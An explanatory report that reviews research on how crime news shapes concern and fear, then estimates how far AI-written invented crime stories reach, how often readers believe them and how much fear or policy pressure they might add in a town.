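Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, found that around the 2008 election, Italians who watched the channels with the most crime news were more likely to call crime the country's main problem. They were also more likely to vote for the centre-right. People who put crime first were almost 25 percentage points more likely to vote centre-right than people who did not. A survey can't show whether the channels affect people's worries and votes, or whether people choose channels that match their existing worries and politics. Separating these explanations requires a change in viewing that the viewers did not choose.

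### When Italy changed its television signal

Italy had such a change between November 2008 and June 2012, when it replaced analogue television with digital, one area at a time. Until then Italians had about seven free national channels. Six of them, which together held about 85% of the audience, belonged either to the state broadcaster Rai or to Mediaset, the company of Silvio Berlusconi, prime minister for much of that decade. On average, the evening bulletins on these six channels carried twice as many crime stories as those on La7, the independent seventh channel, and Mediaset's carried the most.

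The digital signal brought more than 50 new free channels within days. Viewers who moved to them mostly stopped seeing news, because channels without news programmes took about 95% of the new channels' audience. The six old channels' share of evening viewing fell from 82% in June 2008 to 60% four years later. Mastrorocco and Minale combined the viewing figures with counts of crime stories on each channel, and calculated that the switch to digital cut the average person's exposure by 8.4 crime stories a month, or about 12%.

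The timing of the switch makes this a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control sort people into groups almost as a researcher would. Officials set the dates for 16 areas according to the layout of transmission equipment from the 1950s, and local politicians could not change the dates. Regions that switched early and late had similar murder rates, unemployment and incomes. Campania got digital television more than two years before Calabria, though both are in the south.

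For the outcome, Mastrorocco and Minale used a yearly household survey in which Italians name up to three priority problems for the country. In their sample of 139,165 people from 2007 to 2010, 57% named crime, which put it second to unemployment. In simplified form, their equation is

*C* = *α*·*D* + *γ* + *λ* + controls + error

Here *C* is 1 if a person names crime and 0 if not. *D* records whether the person's region has switched or, in a finer version, the fraction of the previous eight months for which the region has had digital television. *γ* takes a separate value for each region and accounts for lasting differences, such as people in one region always worrying more. *λ* takes a separate value for each year and accounts for anything that affected the whole country. The controls include age, education, work, local unemployment and the local crime rate. *α* is the change in the chance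 of naming crime when a region switches, beyond the change in regions still waiting to switch. Suppose the share naming crime fell from 60% to 54% in a region that switched and from 60% to 58% elsewhere. The estimate would be a fall of four points, because two of the six points would have been lost anyway.

Among people aged 50 and over, the switch reduced the share naming crime by about five percentage points from an average of 59%, a relative fall of 8.3%. With the cruder version of *D*, which ignores how long a region has had digital television, the fall was 5.3%. For people under 50 the estimate was close to zero, and for the whole population it was negative but not statistically significant. However, an analysis of regional averages found a significant fall of two to three points for all ages together.

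Older Italians watched more television and used other sources less, which probably explains the difference. Each additional half hour of daily viewing added about 1.5 points to the fall. People who didn't use the internet or listen to the radio also changed more. This resembles the substitution hypothesis, except that these viewers lacked other sources of news. The study does not show whether they also lacked experience of crime.

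Mastrorocco and Minale checked several other explanations. A switch due the following year had no effect on this year's answers, so the regions' answers were not already diverging. The 5% of people who never watched television showed little or no change. Crime did not fall measurably when a region switched, and Mediaset's editors did not start running fewer crime stories. There was no sign in the survey that older people had lost interest in public affairs in general. After the switch, people's concern also followed the real rate of violent and drug crime more closely than before, as one would expect if the old bulletins had been distorting their view of crime.

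Across all ages, the effect grew from near zero in the first five months to about two points after six to twelve months and about four points after a year. It began sooner among people over 50. Younger people showed a fall only after more than a year, and Mastrorocco and Minale suspect that the effect reached them through contact with older people. Conversation plays a similar role in Prieto Curiel and Bishop's model. But the survey question ended in 2010, so the figures for more than a year come from the few places that switched first.

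This is the best causal evidence on the subject, but it has limits that bear directly on invented crimes. The Italian respondents were asked about their concern about crime, but not whether they were afraid. They could name only three problems, so some may have dropped crime because another problem had begun to bother them more, and mentions of the health service did rise. The old bulletins also favoured Berlusconi's coalition, which campaigned on crime, so viewers lost that political slant along with the crime stories. Finally, removing crime news may not have an equal and opposite effect to adding it. Velásquez and colleagues, whose work Andersson summarises, found that negative crime news shifted perceptions three times as much as positive news did.

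The change in television may have affected public budgets too. Mastrorocco and Minale compared police spending before and after the switch in 25 provinces from 2007 to 2013. Capital spending, on items such as cars, technology and weapons, fell clearly. Spending on salaries and other running costs seemed to fall too, but that drop was no longer significant once they allowed for changes common to all provinces in a given year. They point out that the national government sets police pay, so local officials had little room to cut it.

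The researchers suggest that local officials noticed voters worrying less about crime and so spent less on fighting it. That is plausible, but nobody asked the officials. The provinces all lie in Campania, Calabria and Sicily, so the comparison depends on very few switching dates, and anything else that affected Campania's budget around the time of its switch could produce the same result. The researchers also found that the centre-right's vote share fell by 8.8 points in the 2010 regional elections where the switch had taken place. This may be partly because voters worried less about crime, but also because they saw less of the bulletins that favoured the prime minister.

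### Crime near home and crime elsewhere

The Italian bulletins were national, so most of the crimes in them happened far from any given viewer, but a report of an invented killing usually names a particular town. Several studies suggest that distance changes how people react to crime news, and may even reverse the reaction.

According to Sanson's review of the literature, Heath reported in 1984 that people were more afraid when their newspaper emphasised local crime. *Feeling Safe by Comparison* (Liska and Baccaglini, 1990) matched residents' answers to the national crime survey in 26 American cities with the contents of their local papers. Some kinds of coverage were associated with more fear and others with less. As the title suggests, this is probably because readers who learn about murders in another city may feel lucky to live in their own, while local murders offer no such comfort.

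Liska and Baccaglini also found that the official crime rate affected fear through newspaper coverage. Cities with more crime had more crime news in their papers, and more coverage was associated with more fear. If so, residents were reacting to the coverage and had little other sense of the crime rate, so an invented story could raise fear in the same way, even with no crime behind it. But the sample was only 26 cities, and frightened residents may also buy papers that are full of crime.

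Sanson tested the effect of distance with fictitious crimes. Respondents read scenarios in which a crime took place at one of four distances from their home town, then rated how serious it was, how safe they would feel after hearing the news and how likely they would be to take precautions. The comparison by distance used people from Yorkshire, in northern England. Nearer crimes made them feel less safe and more inclined to take precautions, and they also judged those crimes to be more serious.

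The design closely resembles reading about an invented killing in one's own town. Its weakness is that respondents were predicting how they would feel about hypothetical news. Respondents who notice that only the place changes may also guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly.

The evidence on local television conflicts. According to Sanson's summary, Romer, Jamieson and Aday reported in 2003 that people who saw more local crime on television news felt less safe and believed that crime in their area was more frequent and more severe. Yet Mencken found no link between local news and fear in the 2015 data. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can think crime is common nearby without being afraid of it, and American viewing habits changed considerably between the two studies. Still, anyone who cites the earlier study as proof that local news frightens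 people should also cite the later one.

Distance also seems to affect whether people pay attention to crime news at all. In *Exploring Twitter to Analyze the Public's Reaction Patterns to Recently Reported Homicides*, Kounadi, Lampoltshammer and colleagues (2015) looked for tweets that linked to news about London's 98 homicides of 2012, and found some for 70 of them. They could estimate where 94 of the users lived from where they tweeted in the evening and at night. People living within 10 km of the scene sent 53% of these users' tweets about the killings. A circle of that size covers about a fifth of Greater London, so people nearby appear to have shared more. Part of the pattern may reflect where Londoners live, because a circle around a killing in the crowded centre holds far more than a fifth of them. Sharing a story doesn't necessarily mean fearing it, but it does mean that the people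 with most reason to be afraid are among those most likely to hear it.

### The studies that found nothing

A large share of the research has found no link. In *Crime and the Fear of Media*, Ditton examined Sarah Eschholz's review of 14 newspaper studies and 25 television studies. Together, the studies contained 73 tests of whether people who consumed more media were more afraid of crime. In 30 of the tests (41%) they were, and in the other 43 there was no such relationship. When Ditton discarded the weaker kinds of positive result, only 27% were left.

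Those figures still fit a media effect that is weak, or that appears only for certain people and certain kinds of coverage. If media habits and fear were unrelated, chance would produce a positive result in about one test in twenty, or fewer, far below the two in five found. A strong effect on everybody would produce far more positive results than that. But researchers are more likely to publish a positive result than a null one, so the true share of tests without a positive result may be higher than 59%.

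In 2005, Chadee and Ditton also found no connection between how much news people consumed and how they perceived crime. According to Andersson, Shi and colleagues later attributed the absence of a link to one-off surveys, since perceptions form over time. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the one-off surveys that did find a link.

Poor measurement probably explains some of the failures to find a link, because measurement errors tend to hide real relationships. Studies often ask how much television people watch or how often they read a paper, but neither measures how much crime coverage they saw. Ditton mentions a review in which crime took up between 1.6% and 33.5% of newspaper coverage, depending on the paper and the method of counting, so two people who each read a paper every day could have seen very different amounts of it. Fear is no easier to measure. Steven Farrall and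 David Gadd asked people how often they had felt fearful as well as how fearful they had felt, and found that those who reported intense fear had not felt it very often.

Some British researchers therefore gave up on questionnaires. Roberts's *Just Noise?* describes a project in south-west England in which volunteers kept diaries of their anxieties for nine weeks while the researchers logged every crime story in the newspapers. The volunteers were no more anxious in weeks with more crime news. They treated the local paper as background noise and soon forgot what was in it. Stories from elsewhere could even cheer them up, as Liska and Baccaglini's title would suggest. One diarist wrote of the usual reports: "makes one think we are lucky to live where we do".

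In an earlier survey of the same area, a clear majority said that media reports were a key influence on the precautions they took. The diaries showed almost no sign of this influence. People may blame the media for their fears because they have often heard that the media cause them. This is a reason to distrust studies that simply ask people what made them afraid. However, the diarists were volunteers, and people who agree to examine their anxieties every evening may react to the news differently from others.

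The diarists did become anxious when they heard news of very local events, often by word of mouth. A break-in round the corner was enough to make them check their locks. They were writing around the turn of the century, before neighbours had Facebook groups or scanner apps. A phone alert about a shooting two streets away is a media report, but it concerns the kind of event these people took seriously when a neighbour told them about it. The older studies can't show whether readers treat such an alert like a newspaper report or like news from a neighbour, and Andersson's newer study left out social media.

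### Concern rises more easily than fear

In 1982 the police and local community groups in Evanston, Illinois, sent residents a newsletter with advice on preventing crime for three months. Half of the 3,000 copies also listed the serious crimes that people in that part of the city had reported in the previous month, with dates and blocks. *Transmitting Information About Crime and Crime Prevention to Citizens* (Lavrakas, Rosenbaum and Kaminski, 1983) compared 84 people who received the list, 62 who received only the advice and 322 who received nothing.

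| | No newsletter | Newsletter, no list | Newsletter with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought neighbourhood crime had risen in the past year | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| Called burglary a big local problem | 16% | 19% | 35% |
| Felt "not at all safe" outside at night | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Avoided going out alone at night | 13% | 15% | 13% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. People who read the list thought there was more crime around them, but they were not measurably more afraid of it. Among recipients, those who had lived longest in their neighbourhood felt safer. Some residents told the researchers that, after years of reading the town newspaper, they had expected the list to be longer.

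The group had only 84 people, so a modest rise in fear could have gone unnoticed. The advice on locks and watchful neighbours may also have calmed people, and Lavrakas and colleagues warn that the list on its own might have frightened them. Over three months, the list consisted mostly of burglaries and thefts from cars and included no murders. Invented stories are much more likely to be about a killing, and they come without any advice.

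The psychologist Tom Tyler had offered an explanation for this pattern a few years earlier, in work that Ditton summarises. People judge their own risk by what has happened to them and to their friends and neighbours. They mostly disregard media reports when doing so, because the reports are seldom informative, memorable or upsetting enough. But they have no experience of the overall state of crime, so the media do shape their views of it. That would explain why people are gloomier about crime nationally than about crime where they live.

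Tyler's explanation also suggests where the pattern might not hold. A report of a murder on the reader's own street could affect perceived risk in a way that routine coverage does not, because such a murder is upsetting and memorable. A fabricated report could have the same effect if the reader believes a neighbour was killed.

The Italian data fit Tyler's account quite well. The same household survey asked people to rate the risk of crime in their own area on a four-point scale, from absent to very high. These ratings fell gradually after the switch to digital television, but the fall became statistically significant only after two years. Older people's concern about crime in the country, by contrast, had begun to fall within months. Mastrorocco and Minale suggest people rely more on what they see for themselves when they judge their own area.

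The best-supported claim about real crime news is that it makes people more concerned about crime as a national problem. People who depend on crime-heavy bulletins are a few percentage points more likely to call crime a national problem than they would be otherwise, an effect that takes months to appear. It is less certain that crime news makes people afraid. The evidence is strongest for crimes close to home, but even there it consists of correlations and people's guesses about how they would feel. Reports of crime far away seem to frighten few people and may make some feel safer.

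## How many people see invented crime stories, and how much fear could they add?

Nobody has counted the invented crime stories that software publishes, so estimates of the fear they cause must start from indirect figures. The most quoted figure is the number of websites full of AI-written news.

### Counting the websites

NewsGuard's analysts keep a list of websites where software writes much of the content, nobody seems to check it, the site looks like an ordinary news outlet, and readers are not clearly told about the AI. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* put the number of these sites at about 2,089, across 16 languages, in February 2026. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reported 3,006 by 17 March.

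NewsGuard (2026) reports that the number of sites more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 a month. If that pace held, there were about 5,700 to 7,500 sites by early December.

Some of this growth probably comes from better searching. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that for an early count, NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. This method would have missed any site whose owner deleted those phrases. For the newer count, analysts check results from Pangram Labs' detection software. A doubling in twelve months is roughly 125 new sites a month, so 300 to 500 a month is a sharp acceleration, and it coincides with the new detector. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being large.

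Counts of AI news sites vary widely. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. A gap that wide must come largely from different search methods and different definitions of an AI news site.

Even an exact count of sites would be little help in estimating the number of invented crime stories. NewsGuard's analysts say these sites tend to publish dozens of articles a day. If each of the 3,006 sites published 24, they would produce about 72,000 articles daily, but nobody knows how many of those are about crime or how many of the crime stories are invented. NewsGuard says the typical false claims are about brands, health, politicians and celebrities. The most relevant sites may be the 358 that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the invented hit-and-run in San Francisco, because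 that group's sites imitate local newspapers.

In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys real news sites and fills them with AI-written text under the names of writers who don't exist. Its owners claim 50 million page views a month, but one reader can account for many page views, and owners who depend on advertising have a reason to quote a high figure. Thirteen days later, the same reporters wrote in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being, so a large part of the supply can evidently disappear within two weeks.

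Some people may see these stories without visiting the sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Those sites were political, but a chatbot could presumably draw on a fake local newspaper for a murder story too. A resident who asked the chatbot whether the story was true could then get the same story back as apparent confirmation.

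### How far individual fakes travel

View counts for particular fakes are a better guide to reach. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Full Fact and the University of Westminster, collects 112 fact checks, published by Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026, that raised the possibility of AI involvement. The researchers classed 27 of them under crime, justice, law and policing, a category broader than invented crimes.

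Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views. The most viewed, a fake picture of a protest in Turkey, had more than 11 million. A fake video of a member of parliament changing parties had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions, so an item with a small online audience can still reach many people. The researchers think their figures are too low, because platforms restrict access to data and nobody can see what circulates in encrypted chats.

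The fake image of men with axes in a Birmingham hospital was one of the 112. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it, and it had more than 1.7 million views. If each view had come from a different British adult, the image would have reached about 3% of them. The true share must be lower, since Musk's followers live around the world and some people would have seen it twice.

To judge which items could do harm, Full Fact's fact-checkers put each one through a series of tests:

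| Test | Items that failed |
|---|---|
| Is the picture it gives substantially false? | 17 |
| Would it matter if people acted on it? | 19 |
| Did enough people believe it? | 24 |
| Could believers act on it, and would they want to? | 6 |

The remaining 46 items could cause or contribute to a specific harm. An item that failed one test did not go on to the next. AI pictures of a November 2025 knife attack on a train failed the first test, because the attack was real and eyewitnesses had described something similar.

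Almost a third of the 76 items that reached the belief test failed it. The fact-checkers judged belief from evidence such as the audience's comments. For example, a video of a cruise ship pouring sewage into the sea had 1.8 million views, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical. This method is reasonable when nobody has surveyed the viewers, but people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience, and someone who believes there is a killer nearby may act on that belief without commenting.

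The number of people that counted as "enough people" also depended on the harm. A boycott of cruise companies would take thousands of believers, whereas an attack on a building takes one. So an item could fail the test even though many people believed it.

The researchers count only objectively verifiable injuries to people's interests and exclude fleeting emotions such as fear and anger. An invented killing that kept a town indoors for a week might count as harmful on other grounds, but one that only frightened people would be classed with the 66 items with little or no potential for harm. The study is therefore useful evidence about reach and, less certainly, about belief, but it can't be used to argue that most fakes frighten nobody.

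One of its examples does bear on local stories. When a fake image showed the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, on fire after an Iranian attack, people in Dubai knew it was false, and those who believed it lived elsewhere. Residents of a town would find it much harder to check a report of a killing behind a shop. They can't see the spot from their windows, and they would expect an empty street the next morning whether or not the killing happened.

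The sample has two weaknesses that affect almost any use of it. Full Fact chooses claims that are spreading widely or could hurt someone, so the 22 of 112 items that reached a million views don't show how often an ordinary AI fake does. Most presumably reach very few people. AI involvement was also uncertain in many cases. Full Fact was unequivocal about it in 33 items, called it almost certain in 13, and used weaker language or didn't assess it in the other 66.

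Nearly every item in the sample was a picture or a video, and only two featured chatbot text. An article like the one about Bridgeton, or an alert like the one about Mount Vernon Elementary, would rarely qualify, because a story that matters to one small town seldom spreads far enough for a national fact-checker to check it.

AI items made up 24% of Full Fact's fact checks in the study period, up from 8% a year earlier. Some of these fakes will have replaced ones that people used to make by hand, so the rise doesn't show that people are seeing three times as many falsehoods.

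### Do readers believe machine-written news?

The largest experiment on this question found almost no difference between human and AI writing. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, two each of real news written by people, fake news written by people, and AI versions of both. People rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale and how likely they would be to share it. The researchers told them only afterwards that some items contained false claims and that AI had generated some of them.

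| | Rated "mostly" or "completely" real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 57% | 34% |
| Fake news | 34% | 26% |
| AI-written | 47% | 31% |
| Human-written | 44% | 29% |

People could tell real news from fake to some extent, but they accepted a third of the fake items and doubted over 40% of the real ones. Whether AI had written an item made very little difference, and that small difference favoured the AI. The pattern was the same in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine as in the others. Women, younger people, people with less education and people who did worse on a test of careful thinking were worse at telling real from fake, but no group reacted very differently to the AI's work.

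Stefkovics and Gere gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an existing headline and asked it for a short article and a picture, so they tested whether AI can convincingly write up and illustrate a falsehood that a person had already thought of. In Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha's *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), GPT-4 made up its own false claims about COVID-19. The 988 American participants found these claims less accurate than human ones, though they were about equally willing to share both. Perhaps the older model wrote well but came up with poor ideas, which would matter less for murder stories, where the idea is simple and familiar.

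In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), Song, Suau and colleagues had 1,601 people in Spain and Britain read false stories about electric cars, gender and vaccines, half written by ChatGPT and half by people. Overall, authorship made no significant difference to how much readers trusted the stories, although it seemed to matter for some combinations of topic and slant. The fieldwork took place in June 2023, only about seven months after ChatGPT's release.

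Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) make the most sweeping claim in *Can Humans Tell?*, concluding that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, whichever of six models wrote it. Their 1,054 participants used sliders to rate who had written each item and whether it was legitimate, and the ratings for the two kinds almost entirely overlapped. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because about 98% of the items were machine-made. If people saw items in proportion, only about 50 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. That total also conflicts with the paper's statement that each participant judged at least five items, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgments. The conclusion agrees with the larger experiments but adds little to them.

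*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an older experiment by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people were slightly worse at recognising false tweets by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, than false tweets by humans (scores of 0.89 and 0.92). All these studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what software can write today.

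Labelling invented crime stories as AI-written may affect whether people believe them. In two experiments that Stefkovics and Gere review, people judged headlines less accurate when a label said AI had written them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Other work they cite found that labels made little difference to belief or persuasion. The owner of True Crime Case Files dropped his AI notice because he thought it put viewers off. He may have been right, but the research is inconclusive.

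None of these experiments used a crime story. They also removed the name of the outlet, which is often the first thing readers use to judge a story. Readers have more reason to believe an invented killing when it appears under what looks like their town newspaper's masthead than when they rate bare text in a survey, and less reason if they could ask a relative on the police force. For an estimate, it seems fair to assume that people believe a killing invented by a machine about as often as one invented by a human writer, and to treat one third as a plausible rate of belief rather than a measured one.

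### Disinformation and feelings of safety in Europe

People who believe an invented crime story may not become more afraid. The only large study to compare online disinformation with feelings of safety did not measure whether people saw or believed the disinformation. Tang and Lu used answers to the European Social Survey's question about walking alone after dark, from 11 rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2023. They calculated the share of people who felt safe in each of 38 countries in each period, which gave 308 figures. They then matched these figures with the country's homicide rate and experts' ratings of how often its government used social media to mislead its own population, both averaged over the two previous years.

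Comparing each country with its own long-run average removes permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Bulgaria. In that comparison, more government disinformation went with slightly greater feelings of safety, while a typical rise in a country's homicide rate went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of people who felt safe. But many things change gradually over twenty years, and when Tang and Lu allowed for each country's own long-term trend, the homicide estimate shrank to about half a percentage point, the disinformation estimate fell by almost half, and neither was clearly different from zero.

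The disinformation result therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of invented crimes, in either direction. The homicide result is more useful because it gives a rough sense of scale. If a real rise in killings across a country moves feelings of safety by a point or so, a few invented killings scattered over many towns would not show up in national figures. They could still affect how safe people feel in those towns, since a national rate averages the place where a killing happened with hundreds of places where none did.

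Tang and Lu also compared about 408,000 individuals with others in the same country and period. People who used the internet more often felt slightly safer. People who reported that they or someone in their household had suffered a burglary or assault in the past five years were about 14 points less likely to feel safe. Most time online is spent on messages, maps, work and entertainment, so the first finding is weak evidence about the effect of crime alerts. Tang and Lu cite a more relevant 2026 study by Kim, Lee and Armocida, which found that people who use police-scanner groups on social media are more afraid of violent crime. The groups may frighten their members, or people who are already afraid may be more likely to join.

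### Does cheap supply matter if attention is scarce?

Researchers disagree about whether a flood of machine-made falsehoods changes much. Some stress how little effort it now takes to produce them. The Independent reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who studied the false stories after the Southport murders, argued that tools which write about trending topics could have "an outsized impact relative to the effort required". Bashardoust and colleagues similarly argue that AI can turn out dozens of versions of a story in seconds, faster than fact-checkers can respond, and that anyone can use it.

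For crime stories, software saves hoaxers the most work on local detail. An invented murder in a town of 25,000 has a small potential audience, so it was hardly worth a hoaxer's time. When software can supply the detail with almost no effort, every town becomes a worthwhile target.

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued instead that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because misinformation was never limited by a lack of supply. The internet already contained far more falsehood than anyone could read. Most people paid it little attention and got their news mainly from established outlets, while the minority who wanted false stories could easily find them. Adding more should therefore change little for either group.

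The wider debate has continued, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues have reviewed it. They group a 2024 *Nature* article by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues with research finding limited effects, and another 2024 *Nature* article, by Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, with research describing a serious threat to democracy. They argue instead that particular falsehoods affect particular audiences in particular circumstances. Much of this debate is about elections and political attitudes, so it doesn't apply directly to a report of a shooting.

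The view counts of True Crime Case Files' creator are good evidence that demand affects how many people see an invented crime story. His AI-written Christmas romances got perhaps 20 views each, while one of his AI-written murder stories got almost two million. Software made both cheaply, but people wanted murder stories, or at least wanted them the way he told them.

But that also weakens the reassuring conclusion, because it means there is plenty of demand for invented crime stories. Londoners shared news of nearby killings disproportionately often, and most small towns go many months without a killing, so the demand there is often unmet. An invented murder in Bridgeton may be the only murder reported there that month, whereas a false political story has to compete with thousands of others.

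Scanner apps weaken the argument further. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote mostly about content that people choose to look at, whereas a push alert goes to everyone in the area who has the app, including people who have never looked for a false story. Users did choose to install the app, so demand plays a part, but they wanted true reports.

It is less clear whether local detail makes a story more believable to local people, since they can catch errors that strangers miss. Yet *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) found that South Africans were good at recognising true news about South Africa but worse at spotting AI-made fake news about it, and were more trusting of both. Familiar names may make a story feel right before readers think to check it. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it may not apply to stories about a single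 town, which residents know in more detail than South Africans know their whole country.

On balance, the number of AI news sites is a poor measure of harm, as the demand-side argument holds. That argument is weaker when a single story reaches readers in the town it names.

### An illustrative town

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the steps combine. Take a town of 20,000 adults in which 30% see a report of an invented killing and half of those believe it. The number of believers is

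*B* = *N* × *s* × *b* = 20,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3,000

where *N* is the number of adults, *s* the share who see the report and *b* the share of those who believe it. Suppose the town has one real killing every two years, or 0.5 a year, and one invented killing a year. For a believer who also hears of every real case, the yearly count of reported killings goes from 0.5 to 1.5. It triples.

The count triples only for the 3,000 adults who saw the report and believed it. For the other 17,000, it stays at 0.5. The average across all 20,000 adults therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.65, or by 30%.

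Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption changed | People who see it | Believers | Yearly killings, as a believer counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 (3 times) |
| 5% see it | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 to 1.5 (3 times) |
| 60% see it | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 (3 times) |
| 34% of viewers believe it | 6,000 | 2,040 | 0.5 to 1.5 (3 times) |
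| 57% of viewers believe it | 6,000 | 3,420 | 0.5 to 1.5 (3 times) |
| One real killing in ten years | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.1 to 1.1 (11 times) |
| One real killing a year | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1 to 2 (twice) |
| Five real killings a year | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 6 (1.2 times) |

The two belief rates come from Stefkovics and Gere, whose participants believed 34% of fake items and 57% of real ones. The choice between these rates affects the estimate less than the share of people who see the report, which is also the least certain number here. The assumed share of 30% is far above the reach of the Birmingham image, which was at most 3% of British adults. But 30% of the town is only 6,000 people, a tiny audience by online standards, and local Facebook groups might reach that many in an evening. An article on an obscure website that no neighbour shares might get 20 readers.

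An invented killing stands out more in a town with fewer real ones. An American town this size averages about one a year. The invented killing increases the apparent number of killings by the largest multiple in the safest towns, but the multiple also means least there, because eleven times a very small number is still a small number. It is unknown whether people react to the multiple or to the single killing.

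Estimating how many believers would become frightened takes another assumption. One option is to use Tang and Lu's estimate, in which a burglary or assault in the household seems to reduce the share of people who feel safe by about 14 percentage points. If believing in a killing nearby had the same effect, roughly 410 of the 3,000 believers, or 2% of the town's adults, would stop feeling safe after dark. That seems high for a story people read on a phone, but the true figure could be higher still, since a murder on one's own street could be more frightening than a burglary four years ago.

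The Evanston newsletter experiment suggests a smaller increase in fear. Its five-point gap in the share who felt "not at all safe" at night may have been due to chance. Among the 3,000 people who believed the story, that gap would mean 150 more feeling this way, or fewer than 1% of adults. The 17-point gap in the share who thought neighbourhood crime had risen would mean about 510 more people thinking so, so here too the story would add more concern than fear.

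An ordinary poll of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss all of these changes. About 150 of those polled would believe the report, and comparing them with everyone else could reveal a gap of 14 points but probably not one of five. Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because people who were already nervous may be the most likely to believe the report.

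### Why ten stories are not ten times one

Simple multiplication soon produces nonsense. Ten invented killings a year, at 3,000 believers each, would make 30,000 believers in a town with 20,000 adults.

The number of people misled depends on whether the stories all reach the same people. If each story reached and convinced a fresh random 15% of adults, about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰), or 16,000 people, would believe at least one. If the same residents saw and believed every story, perhaps because they had the app, only 3,000 people would be misled, but each would believe in ten murders. Most adults would be slightly misinformed in the first case, while in the second a small group would think they lived somewhere extremely dangerous. Real towns probably fall in between.

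Each additional story also has less effect on someone who believes them all. The first triples the yearly count, from 0.5 to 1.5, while the tenth raises it by about a tenth, from 9.5 to 10.5. Fear has limits too, since a person who already stays in every night can't stay in more. In Prieto Curiel and Bishop's model, insecurity cannot go above 1. If each story pushed a believer to that maximum, five in one week would have no more effect than one, while five spread over five months would cause five separate scares.

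The rate of belief would not stay at one half either, and could rise or fall. Experiments cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues show that repetition makes claims more believable, so a report of a third murder might seem to confirm the first two. But someone who has heard of ten murders and never met anyone who knew a victim may start to question the source, especially if the police have denied a few. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, people who had judged more than about 30 items increasingly called everything fake. Those participants were probably just tired, but constant false alerts might also tire a town's residents.

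Adding up different towns is safer, because the believers are different people. A hundred towns like this one, with one story each, would have 300,000 believers in total. But this relies on the weak assumption that all hundred stories convince equally many people. Most cases that reach the news spread far enough for a police department to respond, and for each one there may be many stories that almost nobody opened.

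## Does crime coverage change what people want from police, courts and governments?

People who come to see crime as a serious problem may want more patrols or longer sentences, even if they feel as safe as before. Officials who depend on their approval may then comply. Nobody has traced a single report from the newsroom to a change in policy, but researchers have tested parts of this process with real crime news, and in one experiment they altered the news.

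### A murder report with a repainted suspect

In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar (2000) used a real television report of a murder that included a close-up photograph of the suspect. They digitally repainted the suspect's skin so that the same man appeared Black in one version and white in another, with no other difference between the versions. They did this with two faces, one of a Black man and one of a white man. The face stayed on screen for five seconds.

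Between 1995 and 1997, researchers paid 2,331 residents of the Los Angeles area $15 each to watch a 15-minute local newscast. Most of the studies took place at a shopping mall, where participants could chat and eat snacks as they might at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a newscast that included a murder story with a Black suspect, a white suspect or no suspect, or to a control newscast without any crime. Participants then answered a long questionnaire. Three of the items were about the death penalty for murderers, "three strikes" laws (which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders) and putting more police on the streets. Each person's score was the share of these measures they supported.

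Among white viewers, the story with the Black suspect raised the average score by six percentage points compared with the newscast without crime. The story with no suspect had a smaller effect, and the one with the white suspect had the smallest. Black viewers who saw any version of the murder story were less supportive of punishment than those who did not see it.

The altered photograph was a false detail in a report of a real murder. But the viewers had no way of knowing that the murder was real, and a competent report of an invented one would have looked the same to them.

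More than 60% of the viewers who saw the version without a suspect later remembered seeing one, and 70% of these people remembered a Black man. Gilliam and Iyengar attribute this to a script that viewers had learned from local news, in which the crime is violent and a suspect's face appears near the end. They counted 3,014 crime stories on Los Angeles stations in 1996 and 1997. Of these, 83% were about violent crime, and two-thirds of the violent crime stories that mentioned a suspect featured someone from an ethnic minority. A fabricated report may therefore turn readers against a group that it never mentions.

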